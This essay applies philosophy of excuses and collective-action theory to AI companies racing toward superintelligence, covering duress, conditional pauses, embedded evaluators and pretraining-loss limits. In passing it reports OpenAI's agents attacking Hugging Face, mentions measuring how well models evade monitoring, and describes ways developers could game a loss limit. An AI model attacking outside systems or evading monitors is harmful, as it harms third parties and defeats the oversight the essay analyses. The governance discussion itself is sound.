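A bank clerk who hands over cash at gunpoint and a clerk who steals it to pay for a holiday are both responding to incentives. The incentive explains the loss equally well in both cases, but it excuses only the clerk who was threatened. So showing that an incentive led to an act doesn't settle whether the person who did it is to blame.

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses, which people often confuse. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses an act admits that it was bad but denies being fully responsible.

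People who blame competition for what AI companies do often use two defences at once. For example, an engineer who agreed to cut a safety test from six weeks to one might have lost their job by refusing. Refusing would also have changed nothing, because the company would have given the task to a colleague, who might have been less careful and missed a danger that the engineer could still catch in a week.

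The threat to the engineer's job is an excuse for agreeing, and it is much stronger if refusing would have achieved nothing. The risk that a careless colleague would do the work instead is a justification. If the engineer is right about the colleague, agreeing was the best thing to do and needs no excuse. Either defence may hold when the other fails. The excuse fails if the engineer could easily find another job, and the justification fails if the colleague is just as careful.

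### George the chemist

The best-known example of the careless replacement comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that if he refuses, the job will go to another man who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly to keep this other man out.

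Jonathan Glover's weapons scientist could say only that refusing would make no difference. George has a better argument, because his refusal would probably make things worse.

A consequentialist would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams considers whether a consequentialist could avoid this answer by counting less obvious effects. George might feel terrible guilt in the job, but if taking it is right, that guilt is a mistake, and a consequentialist has little reason to give it weight. His decision might influence other people, but he isn't well known, and others have probably already made up their minds about weapons research.

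Williams thinks the consequentialist answer is wrong. It makes George as responsible for what the other chemist does after George refuses as for what George does himself. Williams calls this doctrine negative responsibility, and objects that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons may also be central to his life, rather than one preference to weigh against a salary. If he has to set it aside whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

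But Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his second case, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. If Jim shoots one of them himself, the captain will free the rest. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it. Jim would save nineteen people who are standing in front of him, whereas George would slow a research programme by some unknown amount. AI developers believe far more lives are at stake than in Jim's case, but they know less than George does about what would happen if they refused.

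Their justification is also weaker than George's because the laboratory will employ one chemist in that post whether or not he takes it, while a company founded to be safer than its rivals adds a competitor. Suppose a rival working alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company enters, with an even chance of finishing first and a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If the competition makes the rival hurry, raising its risk to 13 percent, the overall risk is 9.5 percent, slightly lower than before. If both hurry a little more, raising their risks to 7 and 15 percent, the overall risk is 11 percent, higher than if the company had stayed out.

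The other difference is that someone else judged George to be the safer choice. The founders of AI companies usually make that judgment about themselves, and they become rich if investors agree.

Williams also says that if Jim refused and the captain replied "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Similarly, a rival's launch can give a company a strong reason to hurry, but the company still decides whether to do so.

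Integrity doesn't require everyone to avoid AI companies, though. George's convictions count against the job he has been offered, but a safety researcher who joins a frontier developer to make its models less dangerous may be acting on the conviction that matters most to them.

### Moloch and the fish farms

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is a well-known account of how a system can trap well-meaning people. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who named what is monstrous in modern civilisation after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Each citizen obeys out of fear of the others, so the country needs no dictator.

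Most of Alexander's examples are more realistic, such as sweatshops, arms races and government subsidies for large companies. Competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, and those who refuse fall behind. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead and all are worse off.

One example, from an earlier essay of Alexander's, is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution. A farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month unless its owner runs a filter, which costs $300 a month. If all the filters are running, each owner makes $700. If one owner, Steve, turns his off, he makes $999 and the others make $699. Others copy him, and when all the filters are off, nobody makes anything.

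A second owner, Ann, is still running her filter after the other 999 have stopped. She is losing $299 a month and will soon go bankrupt. Switching the filter off would let her break even, a gain of $299 a month. Steve gained the same amount by switching his off, so the same incentive explains both decisions. But Ann has a good excuse, because running her filter would ruin her and could no longer save the lake, whereas Steve was making a comfortable $700 a month on a clean lake. People who defend a company by pointing to a system like this usually describe Ann's position, so it is worth checking whether the company is in Steve's.

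In the lake example from "Meditations on Moloch", Steve did wrong when he switched off his filter, even though no owner wanted to ruin the lake or could have saved it alone. The example therefore doesn't support the conclusion of one reader of *Scott Alexander Meditations on Moloch*, a forum post that shared the essay, that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one".

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and that the outcome might change if they were only 95 percent selfish. On this lake, it wouldn't change. Steve's waste costs the other owners $999 in total, so he keeps his filter only if he values a dollar of their money at about 30 cents or more. With 10,000 farms, 3 cents would be enough. The more people an act endangers, the less selfless someone has to be to refuse.

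### Scientists who blame the incentives

Another of Alexander's examples is science, where a researcher who is alone in adopting stricter statistical methods gets fewer striking results than everyone else. In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you* (Yarkoni, 2018), the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni attacks colleagues for using this incentive to excuse practices such as p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.

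Yarkoni gives the example of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who fabricated data for more than 50 publications and blamed the pressure to publish. Other psychologists under the same pressure didn't accept this excuse. Yarkoni concludes that scientists can resist incentives when they think an act is bad enough, so they can also resist incentives to commit smaller faults. However, hardly any scientists fabricate data, so refusing to do it puts a scientist at little disadvantage. The disadvantage can be much greater when someone refuses to do what most competitors do.

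Yarkoni also doubts that honesty hurts careers as much as his colleagues assume. He guesses that cutting corners might raise a graduate student's chance of a permanent research post from 7 to 11 percent, but certainly not from 3 to 80 percent. In a rebuttal in the LessWrong discussion *Tal Yarkoni*, Rohin Shah points out that Yarkoni has no data either. Shah wouldn't be surprised if, for people who follow the incentives and do become professors, doing so had raised their chances from 20 to 80 percent.

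The excuse depends heavily on this number, and neither of them has measured it. AI companies sometimes have better figures. Independent tests would probably add no more than 1 percent to the cost of a model, so companies can hardly blame cost for skipping them.

Shah mainly objects that nobody can resist every bad incentive, so people have to go along with most of them and pick a few areas where they will try to change things. This seems right for ordinary life, but another participant makes an exception for institutions whose job is to find the truth and those that handle highly dangerous technologies. People there who can't resist the incentives perhaps ought to leave. Frontier developers clearly handle highly dangerous technologies if their own warnings are correct.

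Shah does agree with Yarkoni about people who plan to behave better later. Yarkoni could think of at least half a dozen researchers who had promised to stop cutting corners once they were established, and as far as he knew, none had meaningfully done so. After getting jobs they still needed tenure, and then their students needed jobs.

A company can make the same kind of promise. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead doing alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic will have the same reasons to postpone the pause as Yarkoni's colleagues had to postpone their reforms.

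One of Yarkoni's readers suggested that bad incentives favour scientists who were already more willing to compromise, and don't necessarily corrupt good ones. This would weaken the excuse further, because the incentives would explain why a field has so many people who cut corners, but those people couldn't blame the system for changing them.

Yarkoni asks individuals to accept "some (not all)" of the responsibility, although his title suggests they deserve all the blame. They would be like a driver who had a good reason to hurry but still pays the speeding fine. Experimental History's *Incentives are for losers* similarly objects that blaming the incentives implies people ought to obey them.

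### Many hands

If everyone accepts some responsibility, each person's share still has to be worked out. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. One common solution is to blame whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. Another is to blame the whole organisation, which treats the people who objected like the people who pushed the decision through. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

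By this standard, the people involved in the rushed GPT-4o launch bear very different amounts of blame. OpenAI's leaders chose the date, while the testers had to treat it as fixed. A salesperson who had never heard of the tests would bear no blame for them. As the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, responsibility isn't like a bucket that gets emptier as people take some out, so the testers' share doesn't reduce the leaders'.

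Thompson's method works less well when nobody has done anything unusual. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who is about to become homeless. Sandy can't find a flat she can afford near her work, and can't pay the deposit on one further away. Her landlords and employer have obeyed the law, and most people have treated her decently.

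Young distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. The first is liability, which means identifying who caused a past harm and punishing them or making them pay compensation. Young reserves it for people who have done something wrong. The second, which Young applies to Sandy's case, is a shared, forward-looking responsibility to change an unjust structure. It falls on everyone whose ordinary actions help to keep the structure going, and they can meet it only by working with others. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise.

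Ann isn't liable for the lake's pollution, because incentives can excuse her from blame for what she did. But she should still try to change those incentives by supporting a law that makes everyone run a filter.

In the foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that this lets people off too easily. Someone who has a responsibility to help change a structure but does nothing for ten years has failed to meet that responsibility, and it is hard to see why nobody may blame them for it. If Nussbaum is right, Ann can lose her excuse by staying silent for long enough.

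### Soares's condition for building

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar demand of AI developers in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He notes that the leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and say they build it because they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares isn't sure whether that makes it moral to build, or whether being paid billions changes the answer. But he is confident that anyone who builds it has an "even greater responsibility" to do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

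This argument works even if the developers are right about their rivals. If George was right to take the job, he would then have to spend his evenings campaigning for a ban on chemical weapons, and he couldn't use the other chemist as an excuse not to.

Developers can answer that staying at the frontier lets them change the circumstances. CA23 lists two versions of this argument among the best for Anthropic's strategy: commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The company can also point to its support for California's safety law and to Amodei's proposals for slowing the whole industry.

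This answer could justify racing indefinitely, because more revenue always brings more influence. The policies the company asks for when it uses that influence are better evidence for judging the answer. In October 2026, the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

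Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some things the company eventually wants in law. He said Amodei's ideas on pacing, for example, were so new that staff were still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company tells Congress what it wants by circulating a bill.

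Cimino's explanation is plausible, since a law on pacing would be hard to write. But Amodei says that Anthropic was already worried before ChatGPT came out about starting a race. A company that had done everything in its power since then would probably have had some draft language for such a law by late 2026.

Some of what Soares asks for would be far easier to deliver than a law. In September, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to whether Jacob Coxon's warning had really been about Anthropic, and came closest to an answer when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement with a related complaint, that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control "yet races to build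 it first".

"Everything in your power" is too strict if it means that a company must risk bankruptcy for a small chance of changing the law. But it is hard to reject the weaker demand that developers at least do what is useful and requires little sacrifice. Answering Cooper frankly would have met that demand.

### Three tests of the excuse

English criminal law allows a similar excuse, duress, but only for threats of death or serious injury, and never for murder. The defence also fails if the defendant chose to join a violent gang and should have foreseen being threatened by its members. So the courts ask how bad the alternative was and whether the defendant helped to create the pressure. Young and Soares also ask whether the person used what power they had to change that pressure.

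Suppose a junior engineer at a frontier developer earns $400,000 a year and could earn $250,000 elsewhere. The lower salary is still very good, so the pay cut is a weak excuse for staying. A colleague on an American H-1B work visa has a much stronger excuse, because someone who leaves a job on that visa generally has 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. Neither engineer created the race, and neither can do much about it beyond raising objections, signing letters and telling the truth to anyone who investigates. An engineer who does these things has a reasonable excuse for taking part. That excuse wouldn't cover falsifying a test result, for the same reason that Stapel's colleagues didn't accept his excuse.

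A chief executive has a weaker excuse on all three tests. The company might lose its lead by slowing down, but the executive would still be rich. Anthropic's founders can't say that shareholders would have replaced them, because they control most of the votes. Chief executives also help to create the pressure they complain about when they announce ambitious launch dates or raise billions on a promise of rapid growth. Like the man who joined a gang, they could have foreseen what their investors and rivals would do next. Their best defence is on the third test, since they have more power than almost anyone to ask for binding rules. Executives who lobby against rules that would slow their own company have no excuse for racing, but those who lobby hard for such rules have a partial excuse until the rules arrive.

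Investors vary much more. Someone whose pension fund tracks the stock market may own a few dollars' worth of an AI company without knowing it, and has almost no influence over what the company does. Someone who chose to buy shares when Anthropic first sold them to the public gave the company money to spend on its next model, whereas someone who bought the same shares a week later paid the previous owner. Either could easily have invested elsewhere. Having almost no say in the company doesn't excuse them, since Anthropic disclosed this before they bought.

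A large early backer is in a different position, because it may be the source of the demand for fast growth that a chief executive cites as an excuse. Such investors can also influence a company's decisions, as Microsoft did when it helped get Altman reinstated. They could make further funding conditional on longer safety tests.

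## How can individual decisions change the incentives?

An investor who makes further funding depend on longer safety tests changes a chief executive's incentives, because cutting the tests short now costs money. Developers and their employees can sometimes change their rivals' incentives in a similar way, by making promises that depend on what others do, making sacrifices to show good faith, letting outsiders check their conduct, or making private opinions public. They can also help pass a law, which changes incentives even for developers that made no promises.

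### "We stop if they stop"

In the small game described earlier, two developers each choose between racing and pausing. If a single racer would cause each of them an expected loss of 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose developer A promises to pause if B pauses, and otherwise to race. B then chooses between mutual pausing, worth 3, and mutual racing, worth 0.25, so it should pause. But once B has paused, A could get 3.5 instead of 3 by breaking its promise. B will trust A only if something would punish A for racing. A fine of more than 0.75 would be enough, and would make pausing the better choice for each developer whatever the other did.

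If the expected loss is 1.5, the game is a trust dilemma, and A's promise to pause is credible without a fine. A would get only 2.5 by racing while B pauses, so it has no reason to break its promise. B only has to believe that A sees the danger in the same way.

Two conditional promises can achieve nothing, because A and B can each promise to stop if the other stops and both carry on without breaking their word. A promise that takes effect once enough others have joined avoids this problem. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Countries that ratified early therefore risked little, and Russia's decision to ratify in 2004 brought the treaty into force for all of them.

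When a nonbinding statement isn't enough to persuade a rival, a company can take an action that an insincere company would have more to lose by taking. In the trust dilemma, B should pause only if it thinks there is more than a 33 percent chance that A will. Suppose B starts at 20 percent. If A signs a public statement in favour of pausing, which a sincere company would certainly do and an insincere one would do 90 percent of the time, B's estimate rises only to 22 percent. If A instead lets outside inspectors into its offices, which an insincere company would do only 30 percent of the time, B's estimate rises to 45 percent and B pauses. Inspectors also have a continuing effect. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can more easily keep up an agreement to pace themselves when neither can hide its progress for long.

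### One person's threshold

With more than two players, a small change in one player can have a very large effect. Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the standard example, in which a hundred people are deciding whether to join a riot. Each person will join once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins next, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

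If the second person's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first person still starts, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds differ only in that one threshold. A newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker, and both descriptions would be wrong about the people.

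Restarting the process is equally easy. Suppose somebody in the second crowd with a threshold of 50 decides to join whatever the others do. There are now two rioters, so the two people with threshold 2 join, and then everyone else follows. One person's decision has brought in 98 others, though someone with the same convictions in a slightly different crowd might have brought in nobody.

Companies can get stuck in the same way. Suppose that, of four frontier developers, two would each slow down once one other developer had, a third once two others had, and the fourth once all the others had. None of them will go first. If one of the two most willing slows down anyway, the other three follow in turn. This model assumes that everyone can see who has slowed down and that nobody will speed up again. In practice, developers can hide their progress and resume racing whenever they like. Independent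 inspections and laws matter partly because they deal with those two problems.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about AI that automates AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which in Granovetter's terms means that nobody has a threshold of zero.

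The AI staff who signed the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They also asked nothing of their employers, which follows from their diagnosis, because if one company slowed down alone, its rivals would keep racing. Asking nothing of employers also made the statement easy to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

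The site listed 1,171 signatories, and the count later passed 1,300. We can't tell from the count how many were waiting for others to sign. A thousand people might have signed regardless of what their colleagues did, or a few respected scientists might have drawn in everyone else. Stan reported 1,134 names on the first day, so most people must have signed before they could read the public list, though they may have known what their own colleagues were doing.

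John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If 400 people at a company each privately want to slow down but think they are alone, a public list would inform all of them, as well as their managers and rivals, whereas a confidential survey would inform only whoever ran it. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. His point is a reasonable criticism of the request, because companies can at least design a conditional promise without falling behind their competitors.

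### Who has to act on Amodei's plan

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. But he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

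The September essay proposes three steps, which begin with one company and end with rival governments. In November, Amodei added five principles for a law. The steps differ mainly in how many others have to cooperate:

| Step | Who can begin | What it would take to bind everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators working inside the company | One company | A law covering every frontier developer |
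| Risk assessments before training or internal use of a new model | One company | A law |
| Mandatory tests by a public agency or licensed testers | One government | The same law, and similar ones elsewhere |
| A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | One company | A law, with 60 to 90 days as the initial wait |
| Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Companies in democratic countries, together | Government support, and probably a law |
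| Coordination with China and other authoritarian states | Several governments | An agreement whose members can check each other |

Most of what a company can do alone produces information. The wait is an exception because it slows the company down, but Anthropic is trying it for only 14 days. Amodei's essays therefore fit the system-level view of racing fairly well, although he spends much of the second arguing that the danger depends on the choices of people who build AI. He thinks those choices can also include asking for rules that bind his own company.

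### Letting outsiders in

Developers can't publish everything to prove that they are keeping a promise, since some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Embedded evaluators can instead check from inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee, and publish their conclusions without the secrets. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

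Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the evaluators received company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR will publish its assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But a rival can't tell whether a redacted paragraph hides a trade secret or a broken promise. METR could reduce this problem by stating whether any redaction changes its conclusion.

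More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had already signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). *Minimum Conditions* calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, to take no payment that depends on their findings, and to have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, has difficulty meeting the last condition because the two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Accenture's evaluations may be honest, but another developer would have good reason to trust METR's more.

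Giving evaluators access also achieves little if nobody acts on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their conclusions have little influence on decisions. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it benefits when companies give evaluators more access and resources, but a company could easily test the warning by publishing which decisions it changed after an evaluator objected.

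### Publishing training losses

Evaluators can report whether a company kept to a limit only if the limit is clear. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in five has a lower loss than one that gives it one in ten. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

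Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses as a first step, and acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Giving competitors that information makes the disclosure a more credible signal than a statement of support. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the data covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate, developers would take one year to reach a limit that once looked seven years away.

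But OpenAI measured these losses on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Evaluators inside the company could.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model improves through rewards for good answers. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

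Kaplan's other two reasons are about how companies would respond. Companies could, at almost no cost, change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes Anthropic's concern that companies could use the time to find better training methods and might then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

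Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a simple way to cheat a loss limit. A developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company could invent subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit with a reasonable third party as referee, because companies could improve it over time and add other limits later.

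### Does each company prefer the rule that suits it?

OpenAI proposed a limit on loss, and Anthropic wants to add measures of how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A sceptic would expect each company to favour rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Karpf (2026) raised this objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that Anthropic was winning the race and should not be the one to set its pace.

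A company's position relative to its rivals affects which rules it has reason to prefer. Suppose one developer is three months ahead. A ceiling that makes everyone stop at the same level favours its rivals, because they catch up three months after the leader stops. If everyone instead has to wait 60 days before using each new model for research, all of them lose time, but the leader can keep its advantage of about three months. OpenAI, which was behind Anthropic on Karpf's account, proposed a ceiling, while Amodei called a waiting period a promising way to limit AI that improves itself.

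This fits the sceptic's expectation, but only loosely. Amodei also supports blocking models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, which would make a leading company lose its advantage. Kaplan's technical objections are sound whoever benefits from them. Larsen and colleagues, who have no model to sell, agree that companies could cheat on loss and that loss doesn't reflect progress after pretraining. A referee could reduce the suspicion by calculating how long each proposed limit would have held back each company over the past two years.

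### Do rivals follow a good example?

Amodei's "race to the top" predicts that one company's good practice will spread without a law, because recruits, customers and journalists reward it. Events in autumn 2026 provide two fairly good tests.

Anthropic promised in September to embed evaluators, and the promise spread within days. Sam Altman made a similar one for OpenAI on 12 September, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Elon Musk, called for embedded evaluators too. The practice took two months to follow and spread only in part. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

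It is also unclear why OpenAI followed Anthropic. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI also had reason to reassure the public after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's example may have helped, but OpenAI could have made the same agreements without it because of the accord and the attack.

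The practice of publishing training losses spread faster, and in the opposite direction. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November. Eight days later, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called on Anthropic, Google and others to do the same, and Anthropic did so on 4 December. Kaplan wrote that he was responding "in kind", which is unusually direct evidence that one company's decision caused another's. But the practice takes little effort to copy. Google would be a better test, since it would have to reveal its position without having started the exchange or been the first to respond.

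Showing that rivals copy good practices is not enough to support the theory, because the company setting the example also competes with them. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top works to some extent even when the company setting the example is behind, as OpenAI's publication of its losses suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate.

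Whether a leading AI company makes the world safer depends on how much its good example reduces risk and how much its presence adds risk by shortening the time for safety research. Suppose the industry has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company's example would cut that by a fifth, to 8 percent. If the lost research time then raises the risk by half, the result is 12 percent, and the world would have been safer without the company. If it raises the risk by only a tenth, the result is 8.8 percent, and the company has helped. Practices that other companies copy are much easier to count than lost research time, so a company can easily overestimate how much it helps.

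Mowshowitz also worries about Amodei's account of job candidates who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they hardly care about. Rivals would then copy the practice because of a false impression of what candidates value. That might still improve safety, but the improvement would not last if the rivals found out.

### Can the people who know speak?

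Much of this depends on employees who notice problems and talk to people at other companies. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals and the rumours around them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if people could now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone had to guess what was allowed.

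The work of Korbak, Balesni and Wang was closely connected to the promises companies were making. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, which required him to talk to outsiders a great deal. Wang was the first to use the term "pacing" in the sense that the July statement made popular.

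The letter is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive because it gives only one side. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press, and say they followed the company's norms on outside contacts as they understood them. Wang says she opened a sensitive email by accident, through access that the company had given her for recruiting and failed to remove, and that she reported it within minutes. If OpenAI had evidence that they had seriously breached confidentiality, it could have dismissed them without wishing to silence anyone.

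It is better evidence about fear, although its account of colleagues' fear is second-hand. Staff respond to what they think might happen to them, whatever the company intended. In Granovetter's crowd, a small increase in one person's threshold stopped 98 others from joining in. A dismissal that makes many people slightly more cautious could similarly suppress open disagreement, and outsiders would see only that staff weren't speaking up.

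OpenAI had endorsed the July statement, so the signatures of 394 of its employees don't show that staff were free to speak. A better test is whether employees can publicly oppose a company decision and keep their jobs. Some researchers had openly criticised Greg Brockman's political donations, but he made those personally, so that criticism doesn't show what happens to staff who oppose the company itself. One fear expressed in the letter was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That had not happened by late November, when METR was among the four assessors, though METR's access was still narrower than Korbak and colleagues had asked for.

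### When agreeing is illegal

Even developers that trust each other may not be legally free to coordinate. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel that restricts supply.

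Good motives are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court held that this did not justify an exception to the law. AI companies could make a stronger argument, since they would be slowing a technology that might endanger everyone, but few of their legal departments would want to be the first to test it in court.

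Companies have more freedom to act separately than together. Kaplan says each developer could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, and the Sherman Act's ban on such agreements doesn't cover a decision a company really makes alone. A conditional promise such as "We will stop if you stop" may be the most effective thing a developer can say to a rival, but it also sounds like an offer to make an agreement. Agreements about testing methods or reporting accidents would be much safer legally than agreements about speed.

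A government can remove the antitrust obstacle to coordination. In 2020, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic and protect them against antitrust claims. Officials supervised the cooperation and could limit it to what the emergency required. A similar arrangement for AI would need a few officials to act, but it would make a promise to slow down legally safer for every American developer.

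### Slowing down in one country

A US law or antitrust exemption would not restrain AI developers in China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives a response to Amodei from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Amodei mentions coordination with China in both essays, but Lifland thinks he implies that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland expects that reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

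The group estimated how much time Amodei's measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay before AI does all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every new model waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Every new model waits 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from the group's own model, and they are very uncertain. They assume that the waits continue for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days because its other research continues, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If this estimate is right, the delay is also a weaker signal than it appears, because rivals can see that Anthropic is giving up little.

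Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would be a costly signal from one state to another. It would work well if Chinese leaders believed they were in a trust dilemma and doubted only America's intentions. If they believed they were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need an enforceable agreement, and might use the pause to catch up in the meantime.

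Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Rules for American companies could provide much of the benefit if one or two extra years are enough, but if it takes ten, those rules are useful mainly for starting an international agreement.

### What the Paris Call binds

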